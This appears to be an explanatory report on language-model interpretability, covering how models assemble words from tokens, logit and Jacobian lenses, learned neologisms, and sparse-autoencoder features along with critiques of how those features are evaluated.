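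In the first of the model's 32 layers, the classifier was barely better than guessing. Its accuracy climbed between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% in layer 13. The classifier could have learned only which pieces tend to occur together, so the researchers repeated the test on the second-to-last piece, where the pieces so far occur together just as often but the word is incomplete. Accuracy reached only 61%. This shows that words and nonwords lie in different regions of the space, but a nearest-neighbour classifier can't show whether a single direction separates them.

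To find out which word an embedding represents, researchers took words that have their own row in the input embedding table and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they compared the embedding at "ts" with every row of the table. By layer 15, the nearest row was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. When a typo caused the split, the model still arrived at the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

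Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for words that are always split into several tokens and so have no row in the embedding matrix. They took the embedding of a word's last token from one layer and inserted it, as if it were an ordinary input embedding, into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word twice. With embeddings from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the original tokens in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For about 23% of the words, the model failed with embeddings from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's internal list of words, but the first layer may also be unable to use a vector that later layers can.

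The merging has two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier pieces, and this attention then falls by up to 90%. Next, the small networks that process each position separately add a vector resembling the whole word. To test the second stage, the researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed only the updates that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates made almost no difference.

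The model also uses the merged vector. When Kaplan and colleagues split country names in two and asked Llama 2 for the capitals, it was right 88% of the time. Removing random updates lowered its accuracy to 74%, and removing the updates that carried the country's name lowered it to 41%.

### Token erasure

If the embedding at a word's last token comes to represent the whole word, it may no longer encode which token was there. Feucht and colleagues tested this with linear probes, trained separately for each layer on ordinary text. Each probe takes the embedding at one position and predicts the token there, one of the three tokens before it, or the next one.

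The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers at the last token of a name. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer identify "Wars" or "Star". The same happened at the last token of ordinary words that span several tokens, but not at other positions. Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure".

"Erasure" is a little too strong. In Kaplan's repetition test, Llama 2 could often spell out all the pieces of a word from a single embedding, so the embedding must still contain that information in some form. The probing results show only that a linear probe trained on general text can no longer find it.

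Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens, to find which sequences the model treats as units:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\left(\delta_{\text{last}} + \sum_{\text{inside}} \delta - \sum_{\text{outside}} \delta\right)$$

Each $\delta$ is the drop from layer 1 to layer 9 in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token. The term $\delta_{\text{last}}$ is the drop for the last token's own identity. The sums cover the two tokens before each position, and the drops for tokens outside the sequence are subtracted.

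In an example with made-up numbers, a word consists of the tokens "pat" and "rolling". At "rolling", the probability of "rolling" drops by 0.9 and that of "pat" by 0.8. The other three terms measure drops for tokens before the word, and each is 0.1. The score is (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3) / 5 = 0.28. If the probabilities of the tokens before "pat" had also dropped sharply, the score would have been much lower, because the unit would probably have started earlier.

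Dividing 500 Wikipedia articles into units with this score produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 and 900 for Llama 3. About 45% of the Llama 2 sequences were words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. Only 5% of the Llama 3 sequences were words or names, perhaps because its larger vocabulary leaves fewer single words to assemble. Others were phrases such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". There is no correct list to check the sequences against, so an odd one could be a real unit or a mistake of the method. The evidence that models assemble individual words is therefore much better than any available list of those words.

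### Adding merged words to the vocabulary

Kaplan and colleagues tested merged vectors more strictly by adding them to Llama 2's token table and checking whether the model could use them in ordinary text. For each new word, they took the embedding from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word. They rotated it into the coordinates of the input table and, separately, into those of the output matrix, which turns final embeddings into next-token scores. They fitted both rotations on words already in the vocabulary. They then briefly trained the new vectors while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

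For comparison, they also built new vectors by averaging the vectors of each word's pieces. The table gives the share of all tokens each version predicted correctly.

| Text | Original vocabulary | With merged vectors | With averaged pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

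Using the merged vectors barely reduced accuracy and shortened the text by 10 to 15%. Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces worked much worse, so a word's vector is not simply their average.

In Arabic, the model correctly predicted a new word's token in 40% of the places where one belonged, close to the original model's 41% on the first pieces of the same words. In English, it was correct only 17% of the time and often predicted the old first piece instead.

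### The logit lens

Comparing an embedding with the input table shows which word the position holds. A more common method, the logit lens, compares it with the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token. Normally the model uses this matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens uses it early:

1. Take the embedding $h$ after some middle layer.
2. Rescale it as the model would before producing its output.
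3. Multiply it by $W_U$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Convert the scores to probabilities and list the top tokens.

In symbols,

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose a model has three words, with output rows (1, 0) for "red", (0, 1) for "Mars" and (−1, 0) for "dog". Without the rescaling, the embedding (1, 3) scores 1 for "red", 3 for "Mars" and −1 for "dog". These scores give "Mars" a probability of 87%, which suggests that the embedding at that layer represents Mars.

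That conclusion holds only if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last layer. If an early layer stores the two coordinates in the opposite order, the same content is (3, 1), and the lens returns "red" with a probability of 88%. The mistake isn't visible in the output, because even a meaningless vector has a highest-scoring token.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it answers a question with "red" after inferring "Mars". Both words appear in the lens's output for later layers, while the output for earlier layers contains fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

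The lens also does not separate the current word from the next one. In the last few layers, embeddings mainly encode the next token, so a top reading of "house" may refer to the word that follows. Kaplan and colleagues used the input table to avoid this problem. They suspect that the shift toward encoding the next token also explains why they recovered fewer whole words after the middle layers.

### The part of an embedding that a model can put into words

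Gurnee and colleagues correct for the change of coordinates by measuring how each layer affects the output. They change a middle-layer embedding very slightly and calculate how the final-layer embeddings change, at the same position and at later ones. For small changes the relation is linear, so a matrix describes it, called the Jacobian. They average this matrix over 1,000 pieces of text to get $J_\ell$ for layer $\ell$, and apply it before the output matrix:

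$$\text{lens}_J(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

In the three-word example, $J_\ell$ would swap the two coordinates, turning (3, 1) back into (1, 3), and "Mars" would again come first. Averaging over many texts is meant to isolate what an embedding generally makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later in the text. This method, called the Jacobian lens, produced readable words in earlier layers than the logit lens did, but it too gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

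Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a vector associated with one token, so at each layer the lens gives a named direction for each token. The evidence that a direction has the meaning its name suggests comes from experiments that change an embedding along that direction, not from the name, which only reflects how the lens is constructed.

In one of these, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears among the top readings in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the embedding's content along the "spider" direction for content along the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one such unstated step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time.

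They then measured how much of an embedding such directions account for by approximating each embedding as a positively weighted sum of a few directions, much as a sparse autoencoder would. In the middle layers, about 25 directions typically improved the fit more than random directions did. Together, the chosen directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the embeddings.

A further experiment compared this small part with the rest. For each concept, the researchers took the embedding just before the model's reply to a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for other concepts. They split the result into a sum of 16 lens directions, which held 6 to 7% of the variation, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its answer by swapping one part or the other for that of a different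 item, with the two swaps scaled to the same size. Swapping the small part put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they prevented later layers from restoring the concept along the lens directions.

The remainder still affects much of the model's behavior. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's "Spanish" direction with "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So this model encodes the passage's language in at least two ways, and the direction labelled "Spanish" controls its answers about the language but not which language it writes.

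Some information may fall outside the lens directions only because the method misses it. The lens has one direction per token, so it can't name most of the words that Kaplan and colleagues found models assembling. It shows "photosynthesis" as "phot" and "blackmail" as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 common words. They based each word's direction on the average embedding in passages where that word was about to come next. This lens shows "blackmail" as a whole word, and swapping its vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changes the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Its accuracy stays roughly constant for words of one to four tokens, while the first lens's accuracy drops steeply as words get longer. However, the second lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, in place of the step that leads to it.

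### Concepts without a human word

A lens can return only words from a list that somebody has given it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that such a vocabulary is too narrow because people and machines have different concepts. They assume this difference rather than demonstrate it. They propose inventing words for human concepts that we want to teach a model and for a model's concepts that we can't yet name.

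Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) later put the proposal into practice in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added one row for a new word to the token table of Gemma 3, a small Google model, and kept all its other weights fixed. The row started as a copy of the vector for an unrelated word, and they trained it on 2,100 examples. Each example was a question ending with a request for the kind of answer the new word stood for, followed by a suitable answer. For one new word, all the answers were a single sentence long.

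Training changed only the new word's vector, which was usually enough to bring Gemma's answers close to the training examples. Gemma's answers averaged 43 sentences by default, the training examples averaged about one, and the new word closed 98% of that gap. Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The worst result was 36%, for a word meaning long answers.

The researchers then asked Gemma what the new words meant, though its training had included no definitions. It described a word trained on incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model can invent a plausible definition, so they tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's default answers and the training examples each version closed. Figures over 100% mean that the effect was stronger than in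 the examples.

| The new word's training examples | Starting vector | New word | Full description | Some one-word synonyms from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | identical 57%, precise 48%, exact 36% |
| One sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement 86%, text 60%, declaration 51% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | single 5%, solitary 2%, lone 1% |
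| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unrivaled 25%, unmatched 17%, unique 17% |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | tiny 24%, small 14%, little 14% |

The full descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, but a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote each one from Gemma's replies to twelve questions. Those replies could show the trained behaviour, so Gemini may sometimes have described how Gemma wrote rather than how it defined the word.

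The one-word synonyms were much weaker, and many look like synonyms of the word the vector started from. "Exact" and "precise" are close to "accurate", and "solitary" and "lone" are close to "single". Training may have moved the vector far enough to change Gemma's answers while keeping much of the starting word's meaning. If so, the synonyms partly reflect the choice of starting word.

Some synonyms worked although a person would not have chosen them. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average answer length from 43 sentences to 16. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been trained on the new word, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

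This shows that a familiar word can affect a model in ways its dictionary meaning wouldn't predict. But the effect of "lack" isn't evidence that the model has a concept people can't name, because "brief" describes it quite well. The researchers had described nearly all the trained concepts in ordinary English to generate the examples.

One concept in the paper comes closer, because it has no everyday name. Its examples were answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when the researchers put a handful of examples in the prompt, compared with 67% when they used a trained word. People can still define this concept exactly, in terms of Gemini's probabilities, although they may not recognize it when they see it.

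### Mixing two words

The trained words also show that an input embedding doesn't have to come from the original table. The new vectors were often unusually long, yet the model responded to them consistently. So the tokenizer limits the inputs to a finite list, but the layers above it will accept any vector.

Gurnee and colleagues explored the space between two rows. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's input embedding with a mixture of two:

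$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the input is purely country B, and at $\alpha = 1$ purely country A. After each layer they measured how far the embedding had moved from one to the other:

$$s = \frac{(h - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the embedding produced by the mixture, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the embeddings produced by the pure inputs at the same layer. $s$ is 0 at country B and 1 at country A.

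In the early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a 30% mixture gave an embedding about 30% of the way across. From a little over a third of the way through the network onward, $s$ stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$. Inputs near the switching point usually fell clearly on one side or the other, depending on the sentence.

This is discreteness in the sense of separate groups with a gap between them. The later layers' computation produces the gap. The vocabulary doesn't explain it, because the mixtures were not in the vocabulary, and the space doesn't either, because it has room for every point in between. The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries, in sentences that need a single country, not a mixture of two. Properties that come in degrees, such as kindness or size, may well behave differently.

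## Named features in language models, and tests against random directions

The logit lens starts with a list of tokens and finds a direction for each one. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders first learn a list of directions, then look for a name for each. The strongest evidence that directions inside language models stand for nameable things comes from two such studies at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Both studies call the learned directions "features", but this report calls them atoms to distinguish each direction from the property it may stand for. An atom is active on a token if its entry in the token's code is above zero.

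### Arabic script and DNA

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model. They decomposed the activity of 512 hidden units rather than the embedding itself. These units belong to the small network that processes each position separately. Single units were hard to interpret; one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion samples of this activity, and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

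One of its atoms responds to Arabic script. A program can recognize Arabic letters, so the label can be checked automatically. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the atom is active. That share is 25% where the atom is barely active and 98% where its strength is above 5.

The atom also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was off at five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and another atom specific to Arabic script was on in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the atom's strength and the program's output was 0.74.

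To test whether the model uses this direction, the researchers set the atom's strength to zero and ran the rest of the network. The model became worse at predicting Arabic text. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the atom at its highest observed strength, the model continued with text that matched the label. The autoencoder had received no information about the model's output, so these effects are independent evidence for the label.

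Another atom responds to DNA sequences, written as long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. In nearly all the sampled cases where the atom disagreed with the program used to check it, the text was DNA in a format that the program missed, such as triplets separated by spaces. The atom was also active just before a sequence began, on the punctuation in "5'-TCT". So "DNA" is a good label, but the atom also represents that DNA comes next.

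The researchers then trained a second language model from a different random start and learned a separate dictionary for it. The activity of the Arabic atom had a correlation of 0.91 with that of its closest counterpart in the second dictionary, and the correlation for the DNA atom was 0.92. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these atoms for being easy to check.

For a fairer sample, one of the researchers scored atoms and single units on text drawn from the whole range of activation strengths, without knowing which was which. He considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for atoms and 0 for units, which means he could not guess what a typical unit represented. However, the dictionary did not fully account for the network. Replacing the hidden units' activity with the dictionary's reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that those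 units provide.

The atoms might still have reflected patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To test this, the researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new atoms each responded to a single token, and the researchers could not find sensible labels for the others.

### How a program scores a label

People can't check millions of atoms by hand, so researchers use language models to write the labels and to test them:

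1. A language model receives passages in which an atom is active, along with the atom's strength on each token, and writes a short label.
2. A model receives the label and new passages, without the strengths, and predicts how strongly the atom responds to each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the true strengths.

Bricken and colleagues used Claude for the first two steps. For each atom it made 540 predictions, and the score was the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of exact values. Without ties, the formula is

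$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the difference between a token's true and predicted rank. Suppose five tokens have true strengths of 0, 1, 4, 6 and 9, and the model predicts 1, 0, 5, 9 and 8. The predictions swap the two lowest ranks and the two highest, so four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0. The score is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

They also tested whether the labels fit the atoms' effects by showing Claude a label and asking which output tokens the atom made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for atoms and 58% for single units, compared with 50% for guessing.

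Many later studies use a simpler test. The model receives the label and a set of passages, half of which activate the atom, and predicts whether each passage activates it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. Labels that are too broad can still score well on this test. If an atom responds to one bridge in San Francisco, the label "places in California" would separate its passages from random ones, because random text rarely mentions California.

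### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They decomposed contextual embeddings from the middle layer with three dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the embeddings. In the largest dictionary, about 12 million atoms were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the other 65% never were.

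One of these atoms responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. No simple program can recognize every reference to the bridge, so the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to rate how well the label fit about 1,000 of the atom's activations, from 0 (unrelated to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the highlighted words). The label fit very well where the atom was strongly active. The atom responded more weakly to other landmarks in San Francisco, similar bridges, and monuments elsewhere.

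The researchers found it harder to measure how often the atom misses a reference to the bridge. As a basic check, they tested it on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every version, it had the highest average activation of all the atoms. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary had been trained only on text.

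Testing improved the label of an atom that responds to errors in computer code. The atom was active on "rihgt", a misspelled variable name in a Python program, which suggested that it detected typos. But it stayed off when the same misspelling appeared in ordinary English, and it responded to division by zero and other faults that involve no misspelling, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* labels it "code error". When the researchers held it at three times its maximum strength while the model read a correct program, the model produced an error message.

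When researchers held the Golden Gate atom at ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's short post about the study, *golden gate claude*, reports that turning the atom up made Claude's answers focus on the bridge. These experiments show what the direction does at strengths far beyond those in normal text. The 2023 experiment on Arabic, which removed an atom from ordinary inputs, is better evidence of what a direction does in normal use.

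*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name because this atom is weakly active much more often than it is strongly active, and most of the time that it is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already acknowledged that the label fits weak activity less well. They argued that strong activity has the largest effect on the model's behaviour, and that setting very weak activity to zero can make the labels more accurate while only slightly worsening the reconstruction. That argument works if the atom is treated as an on-or-off detector with a chosen threshold, but it doesn't explain what the direction represents below the threshold. The researchers suggest several possibilities, including uncertainty about whether the bridge is present, loosely related ideas, interference from other directions, and a slightly wrong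 label.

### Splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad atom into narrower ones. One of the larger dictionaries from 2023 contained over a hundred atoms that mainly responded to the word "the", each in a different context. If a larger dictionary always gives finer distinctions, it is unclear which dictionary contains the model's own features.

The training objective can reward splitting even when the model stores something simpler. Consider a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. Six atoms are enough to describe all nine combinations, but a larger dictionary may learn one atom for each combination. The sparsity penalty from the autoencoder's loss explains why. Suppose "red" and "circle" are perpendicular and a red circle contains one unit of each:

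| Atoms used for a red circle | Strengths | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "red" and "circle" | 1 and 1 | 2 λ |
| "red circle", halfway between the two | 1.41 | 1.41 λ |

Both rows rebuild the embedding exactly, but the combined atom has a lower penalty. Combining also helps in designs that allow a fixed number of active atoms, since the combined atom takes one place instead of two. A dictionary with spare capacity therefore tends to fill up with combined atoms.

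Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that this happens in practice. Atoms from larger dictionaries often broke down into combinations of simpler ones, so a narrow atom may not be basic. They concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find a single correct set of units.

In the method's defence, a split can reflect something the model does. Different words follow "the" in a mathematics paper and in a novel, so treating the two cases differently can help a model predict the next word. Bricken and colleagues consider splitting informative about how the model arranges related features. A broad atom and its narrower versions may all describe the model correctly, at different levels of detail. In that case the directions are real, but the person who trained the dictionary determines how many are listed.

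### Absorption

In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a fault that is harder to notice, which they call absorption. A dictionary may contain an atom that appears to mean "starts with S" and is active on most words that do. But on some S-words that atom is off, and a narrower atom that responds to the particular word is on instead.

The arithmetic is the same as for the red circle. Suppose the embedding of "short" contains one unit of a "starts with S" direction and one unit of a direction for the word itself. If the atom for "short" points halfway between them, it can rebuild the embedding on its own with a strength of 1.41. Keeping the general "starts with S" atom on as well would raise the penalty to 2. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the general atom stays off for some words that start with S, and a list of that atom's strongest examples doesn't reveal these exceptions.

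In this example, the model's embedding of "short" still has its full component along the "starts with S" direction, where a probe could read it, so the gap is in the dictionary. Monitoring only the general atom will miss cases, though looking at all the active atoms together loses little. The Arabic atom that skips "al-" has the same kind of gap, and Bricken and colleagues found that another atom often accounts for such gaps.

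More training data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5 million to 500 million tokens. Those trained on less data often had less absorption than the one trained on the most.

### Different runs, different atoms

If atoms correspond to features of the model, two dictionaries trained on the same model should contain the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 with dictionaries trained on the same data that differed only in their random starting values. They paired each atom in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity, and did the same with the encoder's filters. Ghosh and colleagues, who review this work, report that the dictionaries contained substantially different atoms.

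Ghosh and colleagues used the same kind of pairing to study the effect of the amount of training data. Their reference was a dictionary trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of a new dictionary's atoms closely matched the reference, and after 50 million tokens, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at both points, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the atoms would stay the same with more training.

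They also proved that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree. One condition is that the training objective has a single best set of atoms, but the proof does not show that this holds for any real language model.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe two findings that qualify Paulo and Belrose's result. Lan and colleagues found that different dictionaries' atoms cover similar spaces, even when the dictionaries come from different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the atoms that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur. For example, two dictionaries might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. The plane is then a stable property of the model, but the axes, and any names given to them, depend on the dictionary.

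These results are compatible with the correlations above 0.9 that Bricken and colleagues found between two models. Bricken and colleagues reported correlations for a few selected atoms, while Paulo and Belrose compared whole dictionaries, so the Arabic atom can be stable even if thousands of others are not.

An atom can also be unstable within a single dictionary. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often active atoms stayed active when a passage was reworded without changing its meaning. They tested GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, using TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ most active atoms for each input. Atoms active on at least half of inputs nearly always stayed active. Among atoms active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the share that stayed active fell from about 65% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 128.

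The losses were concentrated near the cutoff between selected and rejected atoms. Atoms just above it disappeared in 94% of cases, and those furthest above it in 0.6%. A slight change in wording could move a competitor past a weakly active atom. Huang and colleagues note that some of these atoms may properly track wording rather than meaning, and so should change when the wording does. They also added a training term that keeps active atoms ranked above their close competitors, which raised the survival of rare atoms by about 9 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction. So part of this instability comes from how the autoencoder selects atoms, not from the language model.

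### Labels that depend on the dataset

Researchers usually label a direction by looking at the passages in which it is most active, and those passages depend on the text they search. For example, if a direction responds to anything red, its strongest examples might all be sports cars in a collection of car reviews and tomatoes in a collection of recipes. Researchers could then wrongly label the direction "sports cars" or "tomatoes".

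Bolukbasi and colleagues found this effect in 2021 in BERT, an earlier Google language model. The examples that most strongly activated a unit or direction often shared an obvious theme within one dataset but a different theme in another. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion.

Looking at weaker activity helps. Bricken and colleagues sampled the full range of strengths because they had seen many units that responded to one thing in their strongest examples and to several unrelated things in weaker ones. Automatic scoring is a weaker check than it appears, because the test passages, though new, usually come from the same collection as the passages used to write the label. The label "sports cars" would therefore score well on more car reviews. The tests of the code error atom were stronger because the researchers wrote new inputs to rule out particular explanations, such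 as a misspelling in ordinary English.

### What happens with random directions

Despite these objections, dictionaries still do well on the standard measures. They reconstruct embeddings well, their labels predict activity, and changing their atoms changes a model's answers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* whether a dictionary could get similar scores without finding the model's features.

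They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space with 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial embedding was a sum

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is a feature's direction, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings were exactly right. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

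The researchers tested TopK and three other current designs. BatchTopK fixes the number of atoms kept across a whole batch rather than for each embedding, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom, and Matryoshka autoencoders arrange their atoms in a hierarchy. The researchers used two versions of the data, one in which all features were equally common and one in which some were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real text.

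| Design | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the embeddings, but almost all the features they recovered were among the most common ones. The figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is similar, at least 65%, so a figure of this size doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right directions.

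This artificial space is crowded, with 20 random directions present at once in 100 dimensions. Interference typically shifts the component along any feature by about 0.45, compared with a strength of about 1 for a feature that is present. TopK still scored near-perfectly when features were equally common, so an autoencoder could solve the problem. The other three designs rebuilt the embeddings reasonably well, but with the wrong atoms.

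For real embeddings there is no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the embeddings have 2,304 dimensions and each dictionary had 73,728 atoms. They restricted either the decoder, which contains the atoms, or the encoder, which contains the filters:

- In the frozen decoder version, the atoms are random directions that never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
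- In the frozen encoder version, the filters are random and never change. Training adjusts only the threshold at which each atom becomes active and the direction that the atom adds.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the atoms start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

They scored the labels with the yes-or-no test on 200 randomly chosen atoms from each version. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and tested the labels. Fully trained BatchTopK atoms scored 0.90. The paper's summary gives 0.87 for the partly random baseline, and its results section gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. Labels for atoms in the partly random versions included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The frozen encoder did much worse, although about 30% of its atoms scored above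 0.7.

They also ran a probing test and an editing test. For probing, they picked the one atom that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a classifier on its strength alone. For editing, they replaced parts of the code for "Paris" with parts of the code for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there. The table gives average scores for BatchTopK over three training runs with about 160 active atoms.

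| Version | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparisons use different random baselines. The trained autoencoder scored 0.72 on both probing and editing, compared with 0.69 for the frozen decoder on probing and 0.73 for the soft-frozen decoder on editing. No single random version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variation explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. In a later layer of Gemma, the editing test hardly distinguished the versions, which all scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

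The best of the baselines is also less random than its name suggests. Its limit, a cosine similarity of 0.8, lets each atom turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. An atom that started perpendicular to a feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, while two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an atom has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 similarity to a given feature, but it can still learn a good deal about that feature. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the maximum similarity for an atom that started perpendicular fell to about 0.3. The editing score then fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

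The frozen decoder and frozen encoder are therefore more informative. With a frozen decoder, an atom can become active on a sensible set of inputs even though the direction it adds is arbitrary, so a good label for when the atom is active is no evidence about that direction. With a frozen encoder, the inputs that activate an atom depend on a random filter, yet some atoms still get usable labels. For almost any topic, a dictionary with 73,728 atoms is likely to contain a few that happen to correlate with it, and the probing test selects those atoms.

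Partly random dictionaries can get high scores, so a high score doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's features. This doesn't mean that the features don't exist or that the trained atoms miss them, because the test can't separate good dictionaries from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues say that their results criticize current evaluation methods and are not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They propose that new designs be required to beat these baselines clearly.

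The case for the Arabic atom rests on a label that a program could check, the effect of removing the atom from ordinary text, and a close counterpart in a separately trained model. It doesn't depend on average scores. But one part of the 2023 argument is now weaker. Bricken and colleagues found few sensible labels after they shuffled their model's weights, whereas Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and others in which sparse autoencoders found interpretable atoms in language models with random weights.

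### The strong feature hypothesis

Better tests might identify which atoms are real, but they would not show that atoms can describe everything a model does. Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, criticized that assumption in a personal essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The hypothesis is that nearly all features are directions, which is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand on its own. If both claims were true, a long enough list of labelled atoms would completely describe the network.

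Smith accepts that many features are directions but questions the idea that each has a single meaning. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and it is unclear whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a variation on "dog". He also uses his example of coloured shapes to argue that a longer list of features can take us further from how a model works. At the extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every input it had ever received would reconstruct those inputs perfectly without explaining anything.

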